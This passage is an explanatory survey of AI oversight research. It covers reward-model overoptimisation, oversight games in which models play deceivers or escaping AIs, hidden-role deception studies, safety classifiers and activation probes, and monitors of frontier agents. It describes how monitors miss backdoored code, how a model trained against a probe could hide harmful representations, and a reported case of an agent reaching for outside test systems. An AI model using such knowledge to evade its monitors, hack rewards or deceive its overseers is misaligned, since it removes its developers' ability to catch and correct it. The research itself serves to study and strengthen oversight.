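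Periodically training a new checker should help. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a newly trained checker for each, adds βd ln k to the final quality. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further round adds less.

Later work found the same kind of curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning version of the curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. But an imperfect checker doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a checker that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so picking the one it scores highest does no harm. The harmful errors are those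 that favour the kinds of answers that optimisation finds.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows how much the type of checker error matters. Its experiments trained the same model against different checkers for 150 steps and used an exact checker to measure true quality, which started at 0.731. Training on the exact checker raised true quality to 0.871. With one overly generous checker, the checker's score reached 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667. A language model judge was also imperfect, but training on it still raised true quality to 0.865.

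The language model's success may not carry over to longer training or to other tasks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that better reasoning in an evaluator doesn't necessarily make it more robust to being optimised against. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), another survey, reports that combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. It also warns that a model trained against a judge with no reference answer can learn to make its wrong answers more convincing but no more accurate. One remedy it describes is to keep testing the judge on questions whose answers a simple rule can check.

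## Oversight games between models of unequal strength

In most of the experiments on checking answers, the model that wrote the answer was trying to get it right. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies pairs of models with opposite goals. In each of four games, one model is the overseer, in the position of a trusted monitor, and the other tries to defeat its oversight. The researchers tested models of different strengths in both roles to measure how much each side gains from general ability. They then calculated whether a chain of overseers, each stronger than the last, could handle a capability gap too wide for a single overseer.

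### A rating for each role

Chess organisations give players Elo ratings, which convert the difference between two players into a chance of winning. If the overseer has rating E_G and the overseen model has rating E_H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

When the two models have equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If the overseen model gains 100 points, the overseer's chance of winning falls to 36%. It falls to 24% with a gain of 200 points, 9% with 400 and 1% with 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds against the overseer by ten.

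Engels and colleagues gave each model two chess-style ratings in every game, one for catching other models and one for escaping detection, because a model may be good at one and bad at the other. They had the models play each other and chose the ratings that best reproduced how often each overseer won. The 14 models ranged from Llama-3.2-3B to an early 2025 version of GPT-4o.

For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots without knowing which model wrote which. These are also Elo ratings, so a gap of 400 points means that people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. A model's general rating measures its overall ability, while its game rating measures its skill in one role of one game.

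### From general ability to skill at a game

Engels and colleagues expected the link between the two ratings to have three parts. A model that is too weak to play gains nothing from a little more ability. Above some general rating g₁, its game rating rises in a straight line. Above a higher rating g₂, the model plays as well as anyone can, and further ability makes no difference. In the rising part,

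game rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

where E₁ is the game rating of a model that can barely play, g is the model's general rating, and α is the slope. If α is 0.5, then 100 extra general points bring 50 extra game points.

Engels and colleagues asked models to write programs that play a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. With increasing model capability, the programs' ratings stayed flat, then rose, then levelled off, with some exceptions among the weaker models. Once a program used the winning strategy, a more capable model could not improve on it.

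A filter for payment-card numbers in the usual format has also reached the top of its curve. Most things developers want to monitor are more complex, so the rising part of the curve matters more.

### Four games and their slopes

In Mafia, five villagers (the overseers) talk and vote to find the one hidden opponent who eliminates a villager each night. In Debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer judges which answer is correct. In Backdoor Code, the overseen model alters a program so that it passes its tests but fails on a chosen input, and the overseer judges whether the program has such a flaw. In Wargames, the overseen model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the overseer plays the company's monitoring system, and a third model narrates events and decides who wins.

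| Game | Overseer's game rating as general ability rises | Overseen model's game rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises faster | rises more slowly |
| Debate | rises | flat |
| Backdoor Code | nearly flat | rises steeply |
| Wargames | rises | mostly flat |

Added ability therefore helped overseers more in three of the four games. The structure of debate explains this, because if both debaters become more persuasive, the one defending the correct answer benefits too. The table shows the results for questions about common misconceptions. Two other question sets showed a similar pattern, but on a fourth, stronger judges barely outperformed weak ones.

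The flat curve in Wargames is harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues tried changing the rules to make stronger models escape more often, but this had little effect. They suggest that all the models may have used similar strategies. The narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may also have been unable to distinguish a very good plan from a fairly good one.

Backdoor Code's slope, which looks the most worrying for trusted monitors, overstates the problem. Overseers began with an advantage, and even the strongest opponents did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest overseers. Stronger opponents won more often mainly because more of their altered programs worked. When an alteration worked, the overseer was about as likely to catch it from a strong model as from a weak one.

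Suppose a weak model produces a working alteration in 20% of programs and a strong model does so in 80%, and the overseer catches half of the working alterations in each case. Replacing the weak model with the strong one raises the overseen side's success rate from 10% to 40%. The operator faces more danger, even though the overseer's true positive rate is still 50%.

Backdoor Code's scoring also leaves out false positives. The overseen model wins only if its altered program gets through, so an overseer that rejected every program would never lose. A real monitor that did this would be useless, because it would also block every harmless program.

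### Fixed overseers and improving ones

If a developer never changes the overseer, E_G stays the same, and the overseer's chance of winning falls only if E_H rises. As the overseen models improve, a fixed overseer therefore becomes less likely to win Mafia and Backdoor Code, but its chance of winning Debate and Wargames stays roughly the same. A widening capability gap hurts the overseer only if the extra ability helps the overseen model win.

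If the developer keeps replacing the overseer with stronger models, the result depends on both slopes. Suppose the two sides start even, the overseer's slope is 1 and the overseen model's is 0.5. If only the overseen model gains 400 general points, it gains 200 game points, and the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. If both gain 400 general points, the overseer ends up 200 game points ahead and wins 76% of the time.

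If the slopes are swapped, the fixed overseer's chance of winning falls to 9%. Even if both sides gain 400 general points, the overseer's chance drops to 24%. Games like Mafia resemble the first case, and games like Backdoor Code resemble the second.

This also applies to a developer whose best trusted model always lags behind its best untrusted model by the same number of general points. If the overseer's slope is steeper, oversight gets easier with each generation. If it is shallower, oversight gets harder, and the developer would have to narrow the gap to keep the difficulty constant.

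### Chains of overseers

A developer could also try to cross a wide capability gap in several steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and if that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next model. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Each step is easier because the gap is smaller, but the chain fails if any step fails.

The calculation needs two gaps between the first overseer and the strongest overseen model. S is the difference in their general ratings. D is the difference in their game ratings, with one playing as overseer and the other as the overseen model. If both slopes are 1, an opponent with the same general ability as the overseer has a game rating D − S points above the overseer's. Dividing the climb into n equal steps puts each opponent S/n points higher, so the chance that every step succeeds is

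[1 / (1 + 10^((D − S + S/n)/400))]^n

The table applies this to a general gap of 400 with two different game gaps.

| Game gap (D) | Steps | Overseer's position in each step | Success in each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | level | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 200 points ahead | 76% | 58% |
| 0 | 3 | 267 points ahead | 82% | 56% |
| 600 | 1 | 600 points behind | 3% | 3% |
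| 600 | 2 | 400 points behind | 9% | under 1% |

When D is 0, the overseer is 400 points ahead of an opponent with the same general ability, and smaller steps can preserve that advantage. Two steps are best because a third adds another chance of failure and makes each step only slightly safer. When D is 600, the overseer is 200 points behind even an opponent with the same general ability. Smaller steps can't remove that disadvantage, and each added step repeats it.

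Chaining helps only if the overseer has an advantage against an equally able opponent, but that advantage isn't always enough. For example, with a game gap of 300 and an overseer 100 points ahead of an equally able opponent, oversight succeeds 15% of the time in one step and 13% in two. If the game strongly favours overseers, the formula implies that each step should cover about 174 general points.

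Counterintuitively, if the game gap stays at 0 and the general gap grows from 400 to 800, the best chain's chance of success rises from 58% to about 88%. The strongest model's skill at the game hasn't changed, but the models between it and the first overseer are now worse at the game, so the early steps are easier. In practice, though, a model with a higher general rating usually has a higher game rating too, unless its curve is flat.

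The fitted slopes of the four games are not all 1, so Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number grows as the general gap widens. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a limited range of gaps. Beyond that range, the overseen models' steeper slope outweighs the overseers' early advantage, and one step is best again.

### The estimates at a gap of 400

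For a gap of 400 in general ability between the first overseer and the final overseen model, Engels and colleagues estimate that the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Wargames has the lowest figure even though its overseen models barely improved with general ability, so a weak overseer there does not do worse as its opponents improve but remains far behind if it started that way.

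Debate's figure is less impressive than it looks. The judge chooses between two answers, so tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. A score of 51.7% means that the judge gets almost nothing from the debate. (Weak judges with a good critic did much better in the later experiments on code and logic puzzles.)

Engels and colleagues say that random players would almost never win the other three games, but this seems wrong for Mafia. If the first killing comes before the first vote, villagers who vote at random have a 1 in 5 chance of eliminating their opponent in the first vote and, if they fail, a 1 in 3 chance in the second. Their total chance is about 47%, or about 38% if the first vote comes before the first killing.

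The 13.5% estimate is therefore far below chance. A skilled opponent could cause this by turning the villagers against each other, but a straight line extended far enough will predict a below-chance result whether or not it would happen.

The lines extend beyond the data. The 14 models had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so the widest gap between any two was 274 points, and no experiment tested a gap of 400. The estimates also assume that neither side's skill levels off. The true chances of successful oversight would be higher if the overseen models' skill levelled off first, and lower if the overseers' did.

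Even the best of these figures falls far short of the safety standards for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues cite American limits of one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight and one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. A developer would also have to repeat the chain as new models appeared. If each use had a 99% chance of success and one failure were permanent, the chance of avoiding failure would fall to half after 69 uses.

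### Weak points in the calculation

Multiplying the chances of success assumes that the steps are independent. For the two-step chain with a 76% chance of success at each step, multiplying gives 58%. The chain would succeed 76% of the time if the steps always succeeded or failed together, and only 52% of the time if they never both failed. The true figure depends on whether successive models share weaknesses, which they probably do if one company trains them all in similar ways.

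The calculation also treats a win in one game as enough to make the overseen model trustworthy. But a villager who identifies a hidden opponent has only detected one deception, which doesn't improve the opponent's motives. A model that behaved well in one test could still behave badly as an overseer. The chain needs a way to produce a trustworthy model after detecting deception, and the games don't include one.

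The overseen models were following instructions to play a part. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to act against their overseers over a long period, but could not do this with proprietary models. A model may describe an escape in a story without being able to carry it out. Another may refuse the part, as Claude 3.5 Haiku often did in Wargames. Such refusals are weak evidence of how capable the model would be if it had its own reasons to act.

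Chat ratings are also an imperfect measure of general ability, because people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout. Such errors tend to make the fitted slopes too shallow. All 14 models are now several generations old, and none was a reasoning model. Reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before answering, may have different slopes.

### Hidden-role games with other models

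Nobody seems to have repeated all four games with the models of 2026, but several studies have tested models in games similar to Mafia. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 games of *Among Us* with 18 models, in which five crewmates tried to identify two impostors. They found the opposite pattern of slopes. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 had much higher ratings than other models as impostors, but were no better than smaller models as crewmates.

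Those ratings depend only on who won, which may have little to do with deception. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) tested 21 models in 8,718 games of another version of Among Us. The players stated how strongly they suspected each other before and after every discussion, so Mirakhor could measure detection and deception separately from winning.

Larger open models were better at detection but not at deception. When models played against copies of themselves, the average impostor ended the discussion under more suspicion than it started with, whichever model was playing. Impostors won mainly by eliminating crewmates and surviving. In games between different models, crewmates' ratings correlated 0.81 with their skill at detection. Impostors' ratings correlated only 0.22 with their skill at deception, a correlation that could be due to chance.

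Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's reasoning models may therefore have won more often because they played better in general, without their deception being harder to detect. Similarly, stronger models in Backdoor Code produced more working alterations but did not hide them better. Future models could still be better at deception, but both findings suggest that win rates alone are a poor guide to whether a monitor's true positive rate is falling.

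The rules of an oversight game can affect who wins more than the models do. When Mirakhor's models played copies of themselves, crewmates won 92% to 94% of games with one impostor, but only 46% to 65% with two. Detection skill fell much less than the win rate, so the second impostor largely explains the drop. A developer could get a similarly large effect by changing how many models work together, without replacing the monitor.

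*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) suggests that deception may improve faster than detection, but the evidence is thin. Curvo tested three models in ten games each. Traitors played by GPT-4o survived 93% of the time, against 33% for those played by the other two models. However, all the players in a game used the same model, and GPT-4o's honest players cast only 10% of their votes against traitors, so its traitors may have survived because the honest players were bad at detecting them. Curvo describes the experiments as a proof of concept.

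*Game Arena* (2026) has a much larger sample, rating models in 31,472 games of Werewolf, another name for Mafia. Its two best models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, did well as both werewolves and villagers. This fits the finding that both sides' curves rise in such games, but it doesn't show which rises faster.

### When a better detector can do worse

In the Elo formula, a better overseer always has a better chance of winning. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, propose a different formula for a small version of Mafia. A detective knows who the Mafia player is and tries to convince a villager, while the Mafia player tries to mislead the same villager. The log of the odds that the Mafia player wins is

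v × (m − d)

where m is the Mafia player's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them.

If d exceeds m by 1, raising v from 1 to 2 cuts the Mafia player's chance from 27% to 12%. If m exceeds d by 1, the same change raises it from 73% to 88%, because a more responsive villager is also easier to persuade of something false. A monitor that relies on other models' explanations could have the same problem.

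Costa and Vicente fitted this formula to 14,000 games between ten models. On combinations of models left out of the fitting, its prediction error was 77% lower than from always predicting even odds. General ability was a poor guide to detection. Grok 3 Mini, a small model, voted correctly 85.7% of the time, while the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 50.6%, no better than guessing. In one game, the detective made a direct and truthful accusation, and Claude Sonnet 4 voted against the detective.

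### Ability and use of the evidence

A monitor can also detect deception without preventing the harm. In *Thinking Out Loud*, a seller model tried to sell a used car without revealing that it might soon need a $6,000 repair. A monitor with 2 billion parameters read the seller's reasoning and messages and warned the buyer model of any concealment. Buyers who received warnings walked away more often, and the monitor could be useful against a seller with 235 billion parameters. But less capable buyers often failed to turn a warning into a fair counter-offer and still accepted bad deals.

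More capable monitors seem to be better on average. In *Control Tax*, Terekhov, Liu and colleagues found that monitors' ability to tell harmful work from harmless work rises continuously with general capability. But a capable monitor can still fail to use evidence it can see. When Xu tested nine models on detecting leaks of customer data, each fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best possible balanced accuracy in cases where the evidence was clear. Xu detected no link between the size of the shortfall and a model's capability, although a test of nine models could reveal only a strong link. The same models scored at least 99.7% once Xu told them what to compare.

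## Small safety classifiers and activation probes

The narrowest monitors now in use on general models look for one kind of content, such as help with making weapons. Some are small language models trained as classifiers. Others are activation probes, which may have only a few thousand parameters. Both use little enough compute to check every conversation, and developers often combine them.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

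*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system Anthropic built around a "constitution", a written list of which kinds of content are harmful and which are allowed. Anthropic uses the list to generate many artificial requests and answers, adds a large pool of harmless text to reduce false positives, and trains classifiers on both. One classifier screens what the user sends, and another checks the model's answer as it appears.

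To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. Maintaining this short text is much less work than maintaining XCON's thousands of interacting rules. But the list doesn't fully specify how the classifiers behave, because they learn from examples of the rules and may apply the rules differently from how their writers intended.

Anthropic's summary of the same work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), says that a first prototype refused too many harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the improved version refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and needed 23.7% more computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

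Cunningham and colleagues first gave the classifier more evidence. The old output classifier saw the answer without the question, but a sentence such as "two tablets are enough" can be safe or dangerous depending on what the user asked. They replaced it with the old input classifier, which read the question and answer together without any special training for the task. Testers then found about half as many serious failures per attempt. Part of the gain may have come from size, since the input classifier was larger than the output classifier it replaced. The change also increased the compute required by half.

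To reduce compute, they put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It reads every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. A false positive here uses some extra compute but doesn't cause a refusal, so the small classifier can flag generously. Suppose the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. The small one uses about a third of a unit and passes on about 10% of exchanges, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for more than three quarters of that, so the next saving had to come from a first stage that used less compute.

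### How an activation probe works

The simplest probe is linear and uses the formula

score = σ(w·h + b)

- h is a list of activations, often several thousand numbers, that the large model computes at one point in the text.
- w is a list of weights of the same length. To get w·h, multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results.
- b is a constant.
- σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 3 gives 0.95 and a total of −3 gives 0.05.

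Developers choose w and b to fit labelled examples and leave the large model unchanged. The probe is a weighted sum, like Goldberg's models of psychologists, but it has thousands of inputs instead of 11.

*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) explains the success of small probes by the work the large model has already done. To continue a text, the large model has to determine whether "kill" belongs to a threat or to a question about stopping a computer program. Its activations carry the result, so the probe only has to find it there. A weighted sum of words would give "kill" the same weight in both cases. A probe on a model with 27 billion parameters uses that model's interpretation of the text, while a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters has to compute its own.

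A probe's inputs should therefore improve as the untrusted model does, an advantage no other checker in these cases is sure to have. The measured benefit is small so far. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained a slightly more elaborate probe on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Its best F1 scores were 84.3, 84.8 and 85.8, respectively. F1 combines the true positive rate with the share of alarms that are real, here on a scale up to 100. In Zhang and colleagues' safety test, one type of probe scored 80.5% on both the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models and 77.8% on a 27-billion-parameter model, though with 500 test prompts the drop could be due to chance.

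A probe's accuracy also depends on which positions in the text it uses. Zhang and colleagues hid personal information in half of a set of long documents. A probe that was given only the average of the activations classified 72% of the documents correctly, because averaging diluted the signal. Two probes that could pick out individual positions classified all 100 test documents correctly.

Training a probe to score unfinished answers is harder, because the labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for that paragraph towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues give the most weight in training to the tokens (words or parts of words) that the probe scores as most harmful, so the opening paragraph has little effect. They also average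 the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. Each technique helped, and using both worked best.

They tested the resulting probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with weapons. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded. With all three classifiers set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe nearly matched one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat another a third the size. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging its output with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining the two text classifiers, because the probe's judgements overlapped less with theirs than theirs did with each other.

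### The combined system in use

The final system's first stage is a probe that uses almost no compute and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the next stage, so average compute falls from 0.43 units to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. The table compares the four designs. A serious failure is a method that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered at least half as fully as an unguarded model would answer them.

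| Design | Computation (2025 design = 100) | Serious failures found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large saving in computation is plausible. If the 2025 system added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which is close to Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

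The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% of queries with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from something other than the new design. Still, 0.05% is close to the false positive rate that SpamAssassin's developers aimed for. The larger classifier also clears about 99% of what the probe sends to it.

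The last design has the lowest failure rate, but one failure is too few to rank it against the others. If it were no better than the 2025 design, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one failure or none in 198,000 attempts. Experts outside the testing programme also found general ways to get past the third design, which nobody in the programme had done.

A classifier built from Haiku, Anthropic's smallest line of models, can protect much stronger models, which is encouraging given the capability gap. The classifier has to recognise a forbidden subject, which takes less ability than answering questions about it. Cunningham and colleagues tested the 2025 design on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the design that replaced it on the more capable Claude Opus 4, but they don't think the change of model affected the comparison much.

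### Probes against separate text monitors

Oldfield and colleagues compared a linear probe on one layer of Gemma 3 27B with other monitors. They used WildGuardMix, a set of harmless and harmful prompts, many of them written to be hard to classify.

| Monitor | Kind | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (5,377 parameters) | probe | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | general model | 86.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | general model | 83.2 |
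| o3-mini | general model | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | safety classifier | 76.9 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | safety classifier | 69.9 |

The probe had an advantage because it had trained on other prompts from the same collection, and so had learned what that collection's labellers counted as harmful. On two collections with different standards, it flagged 13% and 33% of the harmless prompts. Only about 7% of prompts in the first were toxic, so only a third of the prompts it flagged there were toxic. Some of these false alarms are debatable, since the collections are labelled differently for things like profanity and sexual content.

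Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) made a fairer comparison in *When Do Model Internals Help?* by training four probes and a 7-billion-parameter text monitor on the same data. They also included Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety classifier with 4 billion parameters. On complete answers by Qwen2.5-32B, the two text monitors had AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.996, compared with 0.982 for the best probe.

That small gap widens at the low false positive rates an operator needs. Guan and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to give 1% false positives on one set of answers, then tested it on another. The trained text monitor caught 92.8% of harmful answers with 0.2% false positives, while the best probe caught 89.6% with 3.9%. If one answer in 10,000 were harmful, about 4% of the text monitor's alarms would be real, compared with 0.2% of the probe's.

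The ranking changed when the monitors had to score answers as the model wrote them. A probe that used a rolling average caught 91% of harmful answers and flagged 1.7% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught 95%, usually earlier than the probe, but flagged 5.8% of safe answers. The trained text monitor, which did very well on complete answers, caught only 58% and flagged 16% of safe ones.

Probes need far less computation than text classifiers. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the rolling probe. A probe that reads every layer needs more, but Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a text classifier with 4 billion parameters would still need about 21,000 times as much as that probe. Other options fall in between. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic estimated that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku would add about 25% to running costs. A classifier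 that reused the guarded model's computation needed only as much extra computation as one layer, with little loss of accuracy.

### Unfamiliar cases

Specialised classifiers don't always beat general models at the task they were trained for. In Zhang and colleagues' test on prompts in many languages, GPT-5.4-mini, a small general model, classified 78.1% of the prompts correctly without being given any examples. Qwen3Guard scored 74.5% and Llama Guard 3 scored 67.3%. The lead over Qwen3Guard could be due to chance, and GPT-5.4-mini is newer than both classifiers, but neither classifier's specialised training gave it an obvious advantage.

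The best probe in the same test scored 80.5%, beating all three. Zhang and colleagues then tried the probes on a different set of prompts without retraining them.

| Probe on Qwen3.5-9B | Familiar collection | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for the strongest signals anywhere in the text | 80.5% | 69.0% |
| Uses the model's drafting layer | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| Small network reading the last position | 74.1% | 69.0% |

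Many models now have a drafting layer, a small extra part that predicts several tokens ahead to speed up generation. Zhang and colleagues took features from this layer and trained only about 16,000 to 20,000 parameters for each task. A developer who chose a probe by its score on familiar data would have picked the one that lost 11.5 points on new data. The comparison covers only one change of dataset on one model, so it doesn't establish that drafting layers generalise better, but it shows that developers should test probes on data from a different source before choosing one.

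General models vary widely as monitors. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of them on 3,010 examples, half of which contained misbehaviour such as insecure code, flattery of the user's opinion, or exploiting a loophole in the task. The share of misbehaviour they missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to flag more harmless work (miss and false-alarm rates had a correlation of −0.54), so some of the spread reflects how readily each model raises an alarm.

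Yang and colleagues also trained a model with 4 billion parameters to detect misbehaviour. After training on violations such as insecure code, it missed none of the insecure code in the test, down from 59%, and flagged only 3% of harmless cases. But it missed 86% of the code that exploited loopholes. After training on the full set of 153,581 examples, it still missed 70% of unfamiliar loophole cases, compared with 49% before any training. It had probably learned to treat anything unlike its training examples of misbehaviour as harmless. Narrowing a general model can therefore make it worse at noticing other problems, and a developer who tests it only on its new speciality won't notice the decline.

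### Rules that a person can read

People can inspect a probe's thousands of weights but learn little from them. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) replaces the weights with short logical rules. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features. Only a few features are active at any time, and people can often name them, for example "offers and prizes". GateWatch records whether each feature is present and combines a few of them with "and", "or", "not" and "exactly one of". A spam rule might require an offer somewhere in the message and no personal name at the end.

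Across 24 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B, the rules used an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 logical operations and were 80.5% accurate. A probe using all 16,384 features from one layer scored 81.7%, and the best ordinary activation probes scored 83.8%. But the rules could use every layer and the whole text, while the other probes were limited to one layer at the last token. With the same limits, the rules scored only 74.0%.

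They did best when the answer depended on what a text mentioned. On 13 such tasks, including spam and clickbait, they beat the 16,384-feature probe by an average of 2.6 points. On 11 tasks about relationships, such as whether one sentence follows from another, they trailed it by 5.6 points. One reason is that a short list of features can make different texts look identical. In a test on sad tweets using eight features, 95% of examples had the same pattern as an example with the opposite label, so no rule, however complex, could classify both correctly. Xu described the same problem with leaked customer data, but here it arises because the designer has discarded the evidence. Keeping 128 features reduced the share of such examples to 0.2%.

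A person can also misunderstand what a short rule detects, because language models write most of the feature names and some of those names are vague or wrong. Spanioli and David tested accuracy on fixed sets of text, not on agents carrying out tasks.

Rules can also assist a model instead of replacing it. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) found that adding the results of rule-based analysis improved six weak monitors.

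### Dependence on the untrusted model

A probe has no aims, but all its inputs come from the untrusted model. Further training can change how that model represents an idea, and the probe's weights may then no longer match the representation. A new model has different activations, so a probe trained on the old one is useless on it.

Ordinary changes like these take little work to handle. The developer can run the old labelled exchanges through the new model, record its activations and fit w and b again. Cunningham and colleagues used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 in their experiments and one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the final system. The labels remain valid because they describe the text, and a request for help with a weapon is harmful whichever model receives it. Reusing labels would not work for a probe meant to detect secret sabotage. Two models can write the same line of code for different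 reasons, so labelling it would require knowing what each model was trying to do.

Deliberate or rewarded changes in a model's representations are harder to handle. If a developer trained a model to get low scores from a probe, the model could learn to represent harmful ideas differently while still producing them, much as Gao and colleagues' generators learned to get high scores from a reward model. Guan and colleagues cite research in which altered internal states misled probes. A model must represent a harmful plan somewhere to carry it out, but not necessarily where the probe measures.

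Attaching the probe to a different model that never changes can avoid this dependence. Guan and colleagues fed finished conversations from other models into Qwen2.5-32B and applied the probe to its activations. In one test, harmless further training had weakened the safeguards of a 14-billion-parameter model, so that it complied with 50% of the harmful test requests. Blocking the answers that the probe flagged cut this to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. None of the requests had been adapted to get past the probe.

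This arrangement loses most of a probe's advantages. The second model has to process every conversation, and here it was more than twice the size of the monitored model. It also receives only the text, so it can't detect anything the monitored model has represented internally but not written down.

A developer may also find it hard to notice when a probe no longer fits its model. In Anthropic's 2026 system, the larger classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe flags, so it can't correct the probe's misses. A developer could check for misses by also sending it a random sample of the exchanges that the probe doesn't flag. If the larger classifier began to find harmful exchanges in the sample, the developer would know that the probe needed refitting. This check would work only if the larger classifier could still detect harmful exchanges.

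## Monitors that watch frontier AI agents

An AI agent can do almost any kind of damage through a long series of commands that each look ordinary. A classifier trained on one forbidden subject is little help in catching this, so developers also use general models that can judge what an agent is trying to do. UK AISI says that these monitors typically review both the agent's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them, alongside traditional security and network monitoring.

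### How strong the monitors are

OpenAI's monitors have been about as capable as the agents they watch. In early 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5.4, then roughly its best model, to review coding agents that also ran on its own models. GPT-5.4 had to detect anything that OpenAI would not have wanted an agent to do. Anthropic's Haiku-based classifiers guard much stronger models, but they detect only listed kinds of content. Neither company uses quite the weak, general monitor that control researchers first proposed.

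Conventional security still catches some misbehaviour. In one of UK AISI's tests of hacking ability, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. UK AISI reports that the model tried to reach the institute's test systems by running code on an outside service, which triggered a security alert before any harm was done. People can write rules about which computers an agent may contact without understanding the agent's purpose.

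A monitor also can't catch anything in work it never receives. Outside evaluators who reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 found gaps in what it covered.

### Three kinds of test

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well a monitor can judge a model from its chain of thought. There are three kinds of test, all from their earlier paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*.

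- In an intervention test, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer. They run the model with and without the hint, and the monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the hint influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the monitor looks for steps that the model needed to solve the problem, such as those in a competition mathematics question.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something about the final response. One set uses impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, and the monitor has to predict whether it cheated.

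*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes tests in which the monitor reads the reasoning and some background on the task, but not the final answer.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model may give the hinted answer for other reasons. Suppose it gives that answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% of runs with it. The hint then accounts for 60 of the 80 percentage points, so it changed the answer in only about three quarters of the runs that included the hint and ended in the hinted answer. The scoring uses this ratio because no monitor could find the hint's influence in runs where it had none.

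The main score, called g-mean², is

score = true positive rate × (1 − false positive rate)

A monitor that flags 90% of bad cases and correctly passes 95% of harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. One that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other way of guessing scores higher. Flagging everything or flagging nothing scores 0, so a monitor can't get a good score just by being strict or lenient.

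The score gives the two kinds of error equal weight, which an operator usually can't do. In the table, one action in 1,000 is harmful.

| Monitor | True positive rate | False positive rate | Score | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 0.855 | 1.8% |
| B | 95% | 10% | 0.855 | 0.9% |
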